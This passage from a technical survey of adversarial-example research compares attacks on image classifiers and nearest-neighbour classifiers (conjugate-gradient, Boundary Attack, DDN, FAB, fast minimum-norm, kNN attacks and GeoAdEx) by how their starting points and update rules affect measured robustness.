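| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
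| Manifold regularisation | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

Reversing the directions weakened the attack on every defence, by almost 15 points for manifold regularisation, so the direction matters there. Learning the directions helped less, with adaptive starts beating random ones by 0.39 to 2.51 points on the four defences with the largest drops and by 0.10 to 0.18 points on the other seven.

Choosing starting points by their effect on the outputs mattered much more than learning from earlier successes. In a longer test on feature scattering, with 500 steps per image, accuracy under PGD was 52.98% when the attack started from noise, 38.56% when it used random output directions, and 37.92% when it adapted those directions to earlier successes.

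Liu and colleagues' full attack also stops attacking the images that seem hardest to fool and uses the saved steps on the rest. Across nearly 50 models, it left accuracy about 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack did on average, with roughly a tenth as many forward passes. Some of that advantage comes from discarding hard images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting points.

### Diversity from the update rule

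An attack can also explore more widely after it has started. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* changes the direction of each step and needs no special starting point. Its first run begins at the centre of the allowed region. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and sₖ the direction the attack follows, the rule is

y = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

β = −(gₖ · y) / (sₖ₋₁ · y)

sₖ = gₖ + β · sₖ₋₁

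The attack then takes a PGD step with sₖ in place of the gradient. When the gradient has not changed, y is zero and the attack sets β to zero, which leaves an ordinary gradient step.

Suppose the previous gradient and direction for two colour values were both (2, 1) and the new gradient is (−1, 2). Then y = (3, −1), β = 5/5 = 1 and the new direction is (1, 3). PGD would lower the first value, while this attack raises it.

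The paper compared the conjugate-gradient attack with Auto-PGD on 64 robust models. With five restarts of 100 steps each, it succeeded on more images than Auto-PGD for all but one model. A single run of the conjugate-gradient attack did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the models.

Random restarts had little advantage over extra steps. In the earlier comparison, five runs of 100 steps and one run of 500 steps differed by at most 0.45 points on any model. The longer run used no randomness, so its variety must have come from the update rule.

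The two attacks also differed in which wrong class they moved images towards. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the strongest wrong class changed at least once during the search for 42.47% of images with the conjugate-gradient attack and for 1.36% with automatic PGD. When only the conjugate-gradient attack succeeded, its final wrong class differed from automatic PGD's in 96% of cases. Diverse starts can also change the class an image moves towards, as when the cat picture moved towards ship instead of dog.

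The conjugate-gradient attack's largest gain over automatic PGD was on a network by Ding and colleagues, which was trained to increase each image's distance from the class boundary. Five runs of automatic PGD left the network with 50.3% accuracy, and five conjugate-gradient runs left it with 44.2%. The gain on every other model was at most 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues had also found the odd pattern of successful directions with this training method, so a large gain from a more varied search again coincides with suspected masking.

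An experiment on the same network shows that nearly all the useful exploration happened in the attack's early steps, which served much the same purpose as a good choice of starting point. The attack begins with steps of 2ε and halves them as it goes. When it followed the conjugate direction only until the first halving and the ordinary gradient afterwards, accuracy still fell to 44.2%. With the order reversed, accuracy fell only to 49.2%.

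The paper used uniform noise for its restarts and didn't test the two methods together, so these results don't show that diverse starts are unnecessary. In a follow-up paper, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found that β sometimes reached about 500, which gave the previous direction so much weight that the new gradient had little effect and the attack kept moving the same way. They reduced β in such cases and changed when the step size shrinks, so that successive images were further apart.

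With 100 steps from the original image, the more varied update rule lowered accuracy by a further 0.1 to 0.4 points on most of 30 robust models, and the attack tried more wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, the older version did better in runs of 400 steps or more. Random restarts still lowered robust accuracy for both versions.

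## Starting from a sample of another class

A sample of another class usually lies far outside the ε-ball, unlike noise and output-diverse starts. But the model already gives it a different label from the original input, so the attack can spend its steps reducing the distance between the two.

### A pull towards the other class

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an early attack on detectors of malicious files. The attack used samples of another class to guide the search, not to start it. A detector computes a score g(x) for a file and flags the file if the score is too high. The attacker changes a malicious file, within a maximum distance of the original, to lower the score.

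Gradient descent on g often failed because it reached a flat region. For a small neural network whose output passes through a sigmoid, a curve that levels off near 0 and 1, the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). When g is 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, which makes the gradient very small, as the saturated softmax does in defensive distillation.

Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the file towards n known harmless samples xᵢ:

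F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ exp( −d(x, xᵢ)/h )

The attack now lowers F. Each exponential is close to 1 when x is near a harmless sample and falls towards 0 as the distance d grows. The constant λ sets the strength of the pull towards harmless samples, and h sets the distance over which it acts. The attack still starts from the original malicious file.

They tested the term on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might corrupt the file. Without the term, descent fooled linear detectors almost every time after 5 to 10 additions. Against neural networks, descent stopped after a few steps on most files, which was the only reason these networks seemed much more robust. With the term, far more files evaded them. The term also helped against one kind of curved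 boundary, but it slowed the attack on linear detectors by diverting it from the gradient, which already pointed in the right direction.

The pull toward harmless files also has a limited reach. Biggio and colleagues used h = 10, which gives a harmless file ten keywords away a weight of 0.37 and one fifty keywords away a weight of 0.007. A larger h extends the reach but blurs the individual samples together. Starting from a harmless sample avoids this problem.

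### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reversed the direction of the search. Its Boundary Attack starts at an input that the model labels differently from the original image and moves towards that image. The attack uses only the model's labels, so it computes no gradients.

A targeted attack starts from a real sample of the target class. An untargeted attack starts from noise, with every pixel drawn uniformly from 0 to 255, and draws again if the model gives the noise the original image's correct label. This noise replaces the original image, whereas PGD only adds a small amount of noise to it.

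At each step, the attack first moves in a random direction while staying at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it then moves slightly closer to the original and keeps the new point only if the label remains wrong. If each accepted step removes 1% of the remaining distance, 100 accepted steps leave about 37% of the starting distance.

The attack adjusts the sizes of its sideways steps and its steps towards the original as it runs. When the boundary is nearly straight at the scale of a sideways step, about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack makes them smaller. It stops when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to zero.

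Masked gradients can't misdirect an attack that doesn't use gradients. On networks with defensive distillation, such an attack found adversarial examples at a median distance only 8% larger than on ordinary networks for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks.

Starting from a sample of another class makes the search very long. On an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack made 1.2 million predictions per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack made 16,000 and computed the same number of gradients. In targeted attacks on three ordinary networks, where the Boundary Attack started from real samples, its median distances from the original images were still 5% to 32% larger than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

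Brendel, Rauber and Bethge describe their attack as very stable against the choice of starting point, based on ten runs on one image that converged to two different minima at similar distances. One image is weak evidence, and the experiments in *BOSH* suggest the opposite.

### Following the boundary with gradients

Two years later, Brendel and colleagues replaced the random moves with steps computed from gradients. Their attack works as follows:

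1. Find the sample closest to the original, in ℓ₂ distance, that the model assigns to another class. A targeted attack takes the closest sample in the target class.
2. Run a binary search along the straight line between the two images. Ten halvings locate a class boundary to within about a thousandth of the line.
3. At the current point x̃, compute the margin M and its gradient b.
4. Solve a small optimisation problem to find the best step δ, take it, and return to stage 3.

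The problem in the fourth stage is

minimise ‖x − x̃ − δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to M(x̃) + b · δ = 0, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r and x̃ + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Each step minimises the resulting distance from the original x, in whichever norm the evaluator has chosen. The first condition uses a linear approximation to keep the attack close to the boundary, where the margin is zero. The second limits the length of the step, because the approximation holds only nearby. The last keeps the pixel values valid.

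In a made-up example, an image has two pixels with original values (0.1, 0.1), and the binary search has ended on the boundary at (0.8, 0.2), 0.71 from the original. The margin there is 0 and its gradient is (−3, −4), so the step must satisfy −3δ₁ − 4δ₂ = 0. With r = 0.01, the longest allowed step is 0.1, and the best one is (−0.08, 0.06). This step moves the attack to (0.72, 0.26), which is 0.64 from the original. The distance falls because the first pixel moves 0.08 closer to its original value, while the second moves only 0.06 away.

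If the boundary is straight, five such steps lead to its closest point, (0.4, 0.5), at a distance of 0.5. On a curved boundary, the attack computes a new gradient after each step and adjusts its direction.

Brendel and colleagues follow the boundary because they expect gradients to be most reliable there. They did not compare those gradients with the ones near the original image, so the support for this choice is indirect, from the attack's performance. The design also avoids the constant that Carlini and Wagner's penalty uses to weigh distance against error, and the budget that PGD fixes in advance.

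### Results on six networks

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on six networks with 1,000 images each. For each competing attack, they tried up to 96 settings with five repetitions of each, and kept the best result for every image. One of these attacks was DDN, a fast minimum-norm attack introduced by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

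The table shows robust accuracy for ℓ∞ changes and the median distance to an adversarial example for ℓ₂ changes. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Network | PGD (ℓ∞) | Boundary-following (ℓ∞) | Carlini and Wagner (ℓ₂) | DDN (ℓ₂) | Boundary-following (ℓ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Certified training, MNIST | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
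| Defensive distillation, MNIST | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Logit pairing, small ImageNet images | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| No defence, ImageNet | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The new attack matched or beat the other attacks on every network, but the margin varied widely. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed changes almost three times as large. On the CIFAR-10 network and the distilled one, the results were nearly equal.

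The accuracies can't be compared between rows because Brendel and colleagues chose a separate budget for each network, aiming for about 50% accuracy under the best attack. The logit-pairing network's budget was 0.0015, about a fortieth of the 16/255 at which Engstrom and colleagues had broken it, so its 42.5% accuracy is not a sign of robustness.

In targeted attacks, the new attack did worse than another attack only once, on the logit-pairing network. It left 0.9% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for a version of PGD that uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its steps to earlier gradients, a difference of three images in 1,000.

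The attack's gains over PGD don't track gradient masking. The largest ℓ∞ gain, 14 percentage points, came on the network with no defence. Defensive distillation is the best-known case of saturated gradients, yet PGD did almost as well as the attack there, so saturation evidently did not stop PGD in this test. The attack seems to search better in general, which is useful to an evaluator, but this is weak evidence that it succeeds by avoiding masked regions.

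### How much of the gain comes from the start

Neither the comparison with PGD nor the one with Carlini and Wagner's attack isolates the effect of the starting point. PGD also differs in its loss and step rule. Carlini and Wagner's attack does use a margin-based loss, but it adds a distance penalty and takes its steps differently.

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, ordinary PGD left 60.1% accuracy, PGD with Adam left 53.4%, and the boundary-following attack left 49.1%. Changing only the optimiser therefore closed more than half of the gap between ordinary PGD and the boundary-following attack, which gives a first idea of how much factors other than the starting point matter.

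DDN is a stronger test because it starts at the original image. At each step it moves a fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the total change to a chosen size. The attack increases that size by a small factor if the model still classifies the current image correctly, and decreases it otherwise. With a factor of 5%, a size of 1 grows to 1.05, then 1.10, and so on until the label flips, and then it shrinks. The attack crosses the decision boundary repeatedly while the gradient improves the direction of the change.

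On the same MNIST network, DDN reached a median distance of 1.59 without starting from a sample of another class. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 3.24 and the boundary-following attack 1.15, so DDN closed about four fifths of the gap between them (1.65 of 2.09). In the targeted version of the test, it closed 83%. The other-class start can explain at most part of the remaining gap, because DDN and the boundary-following attack also differ in their losses and step rules. On the two ImageNet networks, however, DDN did worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack, so its design doesn't explain the results there.

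Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) later compared several attacks in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, using 1,000 images per dataset and tuning each attack separately for every image. Besides DDN and the boundary-following attack, they tested FAB, which also follows the boundary but starts at or near the original image. The table shows median ℓ₂ distances for two MNIST networks.

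| Attack | Start | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | near the original | 1.36 | 2.97 |
| Boundary-following attack | random sample of another class | 1.34 | 1.61 |
| DDN | original image | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| Fast minimum-norm attack | both, keeping the better result | 1.23 | 0.94 |

On the adversarially trained network, the two attacks that follow the boundary did equally well, although one started from the original image and the other from a sample of another class. The other-class start therefore added almost nothing. On the network with certified training, it may have helped, because the boundary-following attack that used it needed little more than half of FAB's distance. But DDN, which started from the original image, halved that distance again. An attack that starts from another class can evidently end at a poor point on the boundary, just as one that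 starts from the original can.

All the older attacks did worse on the adversarially trained network in these experiments than in the original ones. The boundary-following attack's distance rose from 1.15 to 1.34, and Carlini and Wagner's from 3.24 to 4.22. Pintor and colleagues started the boundary-following attack from a random sample of another class instead of the nearest one, which may have made it less effective. But the other older attacks also did worse, so the different tuning and test images could equally be the cause.

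### An optional start in the fast minimum-norm attack

Pintor and colleagues developed the fast minimum-norm attack. Like DDN, it alternates between adjusting the size of the change and taking a gradient step within that size, but it also works for norms other than ℓ₂ and uses the margin as its loss. Until it finds a first error, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the margin's gradient. For example, a margin of 2 and a gradient of size 4 give an estimated distance of 0.5.

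An evaluator can start the attack from the original image or from a sample of another class. Starting from another class begins with ten steps of binary search over budgets. Suppose the sample differs from the original by 0.6 in one pixel and 0.1 in another. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the attack cuts the first difference to 0.2 and leaves the second at 0.1. A search along the straight line between the two images would shrink both by the same factor, to 0.2 and 0.033. The budget search keeps more of the other class's features at the same ℓ∞ distance, so it may find an error at a smaller budget.

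Pintor and colleagues say that starting from a sample of another class, rather than the original image, can greatly speed up the attack. They ran every setting from each starting point and kept the better result, so their figures don't show how often the other-class start did better or how much time it saved. On two ordinary ImageNet networks, they started only from the original image, and the attack still succeeded at least as often as PGD in all six tests. For one network and an ℓ₂ budget of 0.15, its success rate was 65.8%, compared with 61.7% for PGD.

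"Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints" suggests that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images explain the few cases where other attacks did better than the fast minimum-norm attack, including DDN's result on the certified network. Flat regions don't convincingly explain that result, because DDN starts at the original image, whereas the fast minimum-norm attack was also run from a sample of another class.

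### A test that changes only the start

The clearest evidence that the quality of a starting point from another class matters comes from an attack that doesn't use gradients. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) improved the starting points of a targeted Boundary Attack on ImageNet. The attack usually starts from the closest image of the target class. That image is still very far from the original, and it differs in almost every pixel, so the attack has to search all 268,203 dimensions.

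They instead pasted a small piece of an image from the target class into the original. To make the model label a picture of a water bottle "lion", for example, they took several photographs of lions and used a second network to find the parts that mattered most for the label. They scaled and shifted these patches at random and blended them into the bottle picture. They made 50 candidates, ranked them by distance from the original, and queried the model until it returned "lion". This usually took no more than 10 queries.

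The experiment used 1,000 images. A run succeeded once the ℓ₂ distance fell below 25.89, the distance that results from changing every colour value by 0.05.

| Start | Success after 500 queries | Success after 15,000 queries | Median queries to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | 4% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, attack retuned | 32% | 96% | 1,028 |

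The first two rows differ only in the starting point, so the 72% drop in median queries measures the effect of that change. The last row also includes retuning, so it doesn't isolate this effect. The patch still led by 10 points after 15,000 queries, but the runs might have converged later, so the experiment is better evidence about the attack's speed than about which minimum it finally reaches.

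Some of the pasted images met the distance limit before the attack had changed anything. Diehl and colleagues concede that a picture visibly containing both a car and a dog shouldn't count as an adversarial example just because the model answers "dog". Part of the speed-up therefore comes from a generous limit. The results also don't show that patches help gradient-based attacks, which need far fewer steps. Brendel and colleagues' attack came close to its final ℓ₂ distance after 10 to 20 queries, even when it started from a full image of another class.

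### Starts outside the budget

An attack that starts from an image of another class can begin far outside a fixed perturbation budget. Suppose the starting image differs from the original by 0.8 in at least one colour value. With a budget of 8/255, at most 4% of the line between the two images, at the original's end, lies inside the ε-ball. The binary search along this line will usually find the decision boundary well outside the ball, and the attack then has to reduce the perturbation until it fits the budget.

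As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the attack may stop just outside the budget even though a closer adversarial example exists. The evaluator then has to count the attack as a failure.

The choice of sample adds another risk, because the nearest image of another class may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary. Attacks that start from another class therefore still need repeated runs. With one setting and a single run instead of five, the performance of Brendel and colleagues' attack fell by 15% to 19%, about as much as that of PGD and of Carlini and Wagner's attack. With one setting and all five runs, it fell by only 4%, so most of the loss came from running the attack only once.

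Evaluators can also convert a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeds, which doesn't require starting from a sample of another class. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success, then used binary search to narrow the range. AutoAttack's automatic version of PGD, run this way, tied with DDN for first place among ℓ₂ attacks on CIFAR-10.

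### Boundary-following attacks in AttackBench

In the 2025 version of AttackBench, Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack is among the five worst on CIFAR-10 for both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ changes. The benchmark compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allows each at most 2,000 predictions and gradient computations per image. An attack gets an optimality score of 100% if, on every image, it finds a change as small as the smallest found by any of the attacks. Brendel and colleagues' attack scored 30.9% for ℓ₂ changes, compared with 92.9% for DDN.

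The detailed ℓ₂ results suggest that the attack usually failed to start. Cinà and colleagues count an image as a success if the network already misclassifies it, so a useful attack must have a success rate above the network's ordinary error rate.

| CIFAR-10 network | Errors without an attack | Success of the boundary-following attack | Average gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 |
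| Certified training | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 |
| Stutz and colleagues' training | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 |
| k-winners-take-all | 34.5% | 34.6% | 0 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 |

On four of the five networks, the attack computed almost no gradients and found adversarial examples for almost none of the images that the network had labelled correctly. On the fifth, where it did run, its optimality was 78.5% for ℓ₂ changes and 90.7% for ℓ∞ changes.

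The low ranking that Cinà and colleagues gave the Brendel-Bethge attack probably reflects failed starts from noise. They used default settings, and according to the attack's code page, *brendel bethge attack*, the software looks for a starting point by adding noise if the user supplies none. Sometimes no amount of noise causes a misclassification, and then the whole attack fails. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about starts from real samples. An evaluator can avoid the problem with a tool in Foolbox, a library of attacks, that draws images from a dataset until it has a start for every input that the model assigns to a different class from that input.

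FAB is a better test of boundary-following itself, since it doesn't need to start from a sample of another class. On four of the five networks, its original version scored between 84% and 97% for ℓ₂ changes. On k-winners-take-all, the defence designed to make the loss jump, it scored 1.4%, while the automatic version of PGD scored 92.8%. FAB still found errors on 93.6% of the images, but at far greater distances than other attacks needed.

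This result limits the argument that gradients are most reliable near the boundary. FAB and the attack by Brendel and colleagues both treat the boundary as locally straight and use a gradient to estimate its direction. When tiny changes to the image make the loss jump, that estimate is poor at the boundary too, and an attack that relies on it can end up far from the original image wherever it starts.

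## Nearest-neighbour classifiers: noise and other-class starts together

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier stores its training examples. For each new input, it finds the k closest stored examples, usually by Euclidean distance, and outputs their most common label. If k is 5 and an image's nearest neighbours are three 8s and two 3s, the classifier outputs 8.

Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers adds noise to every starting point and starts most runs from samples of another class. For k = 1, researchers can compute the smallest successful change exactly and check how close the attack comes to it.

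### Why the vote has no useful gradient

A small change to an image alters its distance to every training example, but the vote depends only on which k examples are closest. The input space therefore divides into regions called Voronoi cells. All inputs in a cell have the same k nearest neighbours and therefore the same label. The gradient of the vote is zero inside each cell and undefined at the borders.

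A new starting point alone can't help the attacker, because the gradient is zero in every cell. The attacker first needs a differentiable substitute for the vote.

### Neighbours inside a network

kNN on raw pixels is inaccurate on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, instead compare images using the internal features of a neural network. Each layer of the network turns the image into a new list of numbers, and at each layer Deep kNN finds the 75 training images with the most similar lists.

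For each label j, it counts the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. It then compares this count, α(x, j), with the counts for several hundred held-out images and their true labels:

pⱼ(x) = share of held-out images with a count of at least α(x, j)

The method outputs the label with the highest p, and that p is the prediction's credibility. For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are 3s, the count for "3" is 10, the number of neighbours with other labels. If 60% of the held-out images have a count of 10 or more, the credibility is 0.6. Adversarial examples should have low credibility, because their neighbours tend to have different labels from one another.

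Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on their own defence, Deep kNN. It picks one guide image from another class and changes the input until its first-layer features resemble the guide's. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack fooled Deep kNN on only 19.6% of MNIST images.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) argued in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that the attacker doesn't have to match a particular image, as this single-guide attack requires, but only has to change the labels of enough neighbours. Their attack uses many guide samples and replaces each neighbour's vote with a sigmoid that falls from 1 to 0 as the guide comes within a threshold distance η. At a budget of 0.2, it cut Deep kNN's accuracy on MNIST to 17.44%, compared with 88.91% under the single-guide attack.

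The sigmoid also saturates. At the steepness used, its slope is 1 at the threshold but only about 0.00002 for a guide 3 units beyond it, so distant guides barely affect the search. The 2019 attack also chose η and the guide samples only once, although an image's neighbours change as it moves.

### The substitute loss

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the sigmoid with a function that doesn't flatten out at large distances. For an image x, the new attack solves

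minimise Σ max( wᵢ · ( ‖x̃ᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η² ) + Δ, 0 ) + c · ‖δ‖² over δ

- The x̃ᵢ are the guide samples. Half are the nearest training examples with the correct label, and half are nearby examples from a single wrong class.
- The weight wᵢ is 1 for a guide from the wrong class and −1 for one with the correct label.
- The threshold η is the distance from the current image to its k-th nearest neighbour. Only examples within this distance have a vote.
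- The small constant Δ, such as 0.00001, prevents ties.
- The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts. The attack looks for a good value by binary search.

A guide adds to the loss when it is from the wrong class and too far away to vote, or from the correct class and close enough to vote. The attack therefore moves the image towards the wrong class and away from its own.

In a made-up example with k = 1, an image has two pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5). The correct-class guide is A = (0.4, 0.9) and the wrong-class guide is B = (0.7, 0.5). The squared distances from x are 0.20 to A and 0.25 to B, so A is the nearest neighbour, η² is 0.20 and the classifier labels x correctly. B contributes 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 to the loss, and A contributes only Δ.

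The gradient of B's term is 2(x − B) = (−1.0, 0), and the gradient of A's term is −2(x − A) = (0.4, 0.8). Their sum is (−0.6, 0.8). The distance penalty has no gradient yet, because δ is zero. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the image in the direction (0.6, −0.8), which brings it closer to B and further from A. After a move of length 0.05 it reaches (0.23, 0.46), where both squared distances are 0.2225. Any further move in this direction makes B the nearest neighbour and changes the label.

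This is the shortest route to an error. Without A, the attack would move straight towards B and reach the boundary only after moving 0.083, about two thirds further. The 2019 attack used only wrong-class guides, so it lacked this correction.

### One clean start and q others

The full attack runs q + 1 times:

1. The first run starts at the original image. Each later run starts at one of the q nearest samples of another class.
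2. The attack adds Gaussian noise to the starting point, including the one at the original image.
3. It takes gradient steps on the substitute loss and updates η and the guide samples every p steps.
4. It repeats the search with different values of c.
5. It keeps the smallest change that makes the real classifier err.

When testing ordinary kNN, Sitawarin and Wagner used q = 3 and p = 20, so each image had four starts.

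The noise is written as N(0, 0.01), where the second number normally gives the variance. That would mean a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and a typical length of 2.8 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, before any limits on pixel values. Many of the changes the attack ends up with are no larger than this. If 0.01 is instead the standard deviation, the typical length is only 0.28.

In the two-pixel example, an attack that starts at B already has an image with the wrong label. Neither guide gives it a direction there, so only the distance penalty acts, moving the image straight back towards x. The image reaches the boundary 0.083 from x. To find the closest error, the attack must then move along the boundary with the help of the guide terms, much as the boundary-following attacks do.

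### Results on seven models

Sitawarin and Wagner compared their two attacks on 100 correctly classified MNIST images per model. They tested ordinary kNN, Deep kNN, a single-layer version from their earlier paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), and a defence by Dubey and colleagues that combines features from several layers. They built each defence once on an ordinary network and once on an adversarially trained one. The table shows the average ℓ₂ size of the changes, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

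| Model | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kNN, k = 5 | 3.32 (97%) | 2.19 |
| Deep kNN | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer Deep kNN | 2.10 (94%) | 1.52 |
| Single-layer Deep kNN, adversarially trained | 2.93 (97%) | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained | 2.70 | 2.40 |

The new attack succeeded on every image and found smaller changes on every model, by 8% to 37%. Without nearest-neighbour search, the ordinary network needed an average change of 1.40 and the adversarially trained one needed 2.83. Ordinary kNN and one of the defences had seemed more robust than the adversarially trained network under the 2019 attack, but no model did under the 2020 attack.

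That last comparison may be unfair to the nearest-neighbour models. Sitawarin and Wagner measured the two plain networks with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which greatly overestimated the distance for the adversarially trained MNIST network in Brendel and colleagues' tests. So 2.83 is an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it, perhaps below some of the figures for the defences.

The defences were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. The adversarially trained single-layer version labelled 98.71% of them correctly, compared with 96.47% for the adversarially trained network alone.

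Deep kNN's vote is easier to fool than its credibility score. The smallest image changes that the 2020 attack found against Deep kNN produced images with very low credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner required a credibility of at least 0.275, the average change rose from 1.75 to 3.39, and when they required the maximum of 1, it rose to 4.03. Changes of this size are clearly visible.

But in the 2019 tests, rejecting low-credibility inputs at a threshold of 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.83% to 91.15%, and 28% of the adversarial examples made with a budget of 0.2 still passed.

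### The exact answer for one neighbour

For k = 1, an error means that some wrong-class example xⱼ is closer to the changed image than every correct-class example xᵢ. Written out, each comparison between two distances becomes a linear condition, because the term ‖x + δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels:

δ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) ≥ ( ‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖² ) / 2

The attacker finds the smallest δ that meets these conditions for one xⱼ, repeats this for every other wrong-class example and keeps the smallest δ overall. Each of these problems is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. In the two-pixel example, the condition is δ · (0.3, −0.4) ≥ 0.025, and the smallest solution has length 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, as before.

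Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) developed an exact attack of this kind in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. But the number of cells can grow very quickly with k. With 2,000 training examples, there are about 1.3 billion possible sets of three neighbours and 265 trillion sets of five. So they also proposed an approximate version that searches only the cells around nearby samples of other classes.

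Sitawarin and Wagner compared the methods on 200 images of 3s and 5s, with 2,000 training examples. The approximate version searched 50 cells per image.

| k | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Yang and colleagues, approximate | Yang and colleagues, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4337 | 2.7475 | 2.4753 | 2.4753 |
| 3 | 3.9132 | 2.9671 | 2.9857 | too slow |
| 5 | 3.9757 | 3.0913 | 3.2473 | too slow |

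For k = 1, the 2020 attack's changes were 11% larger than necessary on average, compared with 39% for the 2019 attack. The 2020 attack took about 5 minutes, while the exact method took 30 hours. For k = 3 and k = 5, it beat the approximate method by 0.6% and 4.8%, respectively, in less than 1% of the time, but without an exact answer, it was unclear how much better an attack could do.

Exact methods of this kind don't extend to Deep kNN, because the conditions are linear in the network's features but not in the pixels that the attacker controls.

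### Choosing a sample and choosing a route

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) stated that for k = 1 the best adversarial example always lies on a straight line between the image and a training sample of another class. The two-pixel example shows that this is wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues also disproved this claim in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019), using a geometric counterexample in which the straight line can be arbitrarily bad.

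They also measured the error on 100 MNIST images, using their own fast version of the exact method. This version first discards wrong-class examples that can't give the best answer, which left an average of 2.53 problems to solve out of about 54,000.

| Method for k = 1 | Average change |
|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1.491 |
| Shortest route to the cell of the nearest other-class sample | 1.530 |
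| Attack on a smoothed version of the classifier | 1.616 |
| Straight lines towards other-class samples, best of ten | 1.755 |
| Straight line towards the nearest other-class sample | 1.851 |

These figures separate the effect of the chosen sample from the effect of the route. Taking the shortest route to the cell of the nearest other-class sample gave changes only 2.6% larger than necessary, so that sample was usually a good target. Moving straight towards a nearby sample gave changes 24% larger than necessary, and trying ten samples reduced the excess only to 18%.

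An attack that starts at a nearby sample of another class therefore probably searches the right area, but it still has to find a good path back to the original input. The difficulty of finding that path may explain much of the 2020 attack's remaining 11% excess, although that figure comes from a different and much smaller training set.

### A search through neighbouring cells

GeoAdEx, a geometric attack from *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021), shows how much the 2020 attack can miss when k is larger than 1. GeoAdEx searches outwards from the original image, one cell at a time. It lists the walls of the current cell by distance from the image and crosses the nearest one. If the next cell has the correct label, it adds that cell's walls to the list and again crosses the nearest wall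 that leads to a new cell.

Because the search always takes the nearest wall, the first wall that leads to a wrong label gives the smallest possible change. If the search stops early, the distance to the last wall it took is a lower bound on the size of a successful change.

Both guarantees apply only to the full version, which is too slow for large datasets. The practical version considers a limited number of training examples when looking for neighbouring cells. Any input it returns is misclassified, but a closer misclassified input may exist.

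Sitawarin and colleagues tested the practical version on seven datasets. For k = 3 and k = 5, it found smaller average changes than the 2020 attack on all of them, though often by only a few per cent. The largest gains were on Covtype and Diabetes. On Covtype with k = 3, the average change was 0.145, against 0.193 for the 2020 attack, so the older attack's changes were on average at least 33 per cent larger than necessary.

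GeoAdEx helps most when examples of different classes lie close together. Small cells with a wrong label can then lie near the original image, and an attack that follows a few guide samples can miss them.

For k = 7, the 2020 attack did slightly better than GeoAdEx on three of the seven datasets. GeoAdEx starts with the distance the 2020 attack found and ignores all walls beyond it, so it shouldn't do worse if both use the same settings and data. The differences were within the margins of error and may reflect different settings or random splits of the data.

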